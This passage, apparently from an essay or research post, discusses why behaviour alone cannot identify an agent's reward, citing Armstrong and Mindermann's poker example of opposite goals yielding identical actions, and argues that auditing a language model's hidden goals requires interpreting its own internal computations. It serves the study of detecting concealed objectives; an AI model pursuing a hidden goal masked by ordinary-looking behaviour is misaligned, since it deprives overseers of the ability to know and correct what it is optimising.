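*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) makes a similar argument about people. It proposes that people act by completing patterns learned from their social surroundings, that rational choice is one of the patterns they can learn, and that preferences result from this process rather than cause it. The paper claims that its theory explains everything reward-based theories do, with fewer assumptions, and is therefore the better explanation. That conclusion relies on the kind of simplicity argument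 that Armstrong and Mindermann show cannot identify a reward. Their simplest planner-reward pairs include two with a reward as well as one without.

Evidence from inside an agent could help distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She might be trying to win his money, judging from her cards that she will probably win, or trying to flatter him by losing, judging from his confidence that she will probably lose. She calls in both cases, although the two rewards are exact opposites. Someone who could read her decision procedure would see whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above or below 50%.

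For a language model, this means studying the audited model's own computations. The features that Beigi and colleagues found belong to the new reward network, which could predict the model's responses by a completely different process. Researchers would also have to establish what each quantity inside the audited model represents, because a trained network's variables have no labels. Alice's procedure is easy to interpret only because its variables have names such as "chance of winning".
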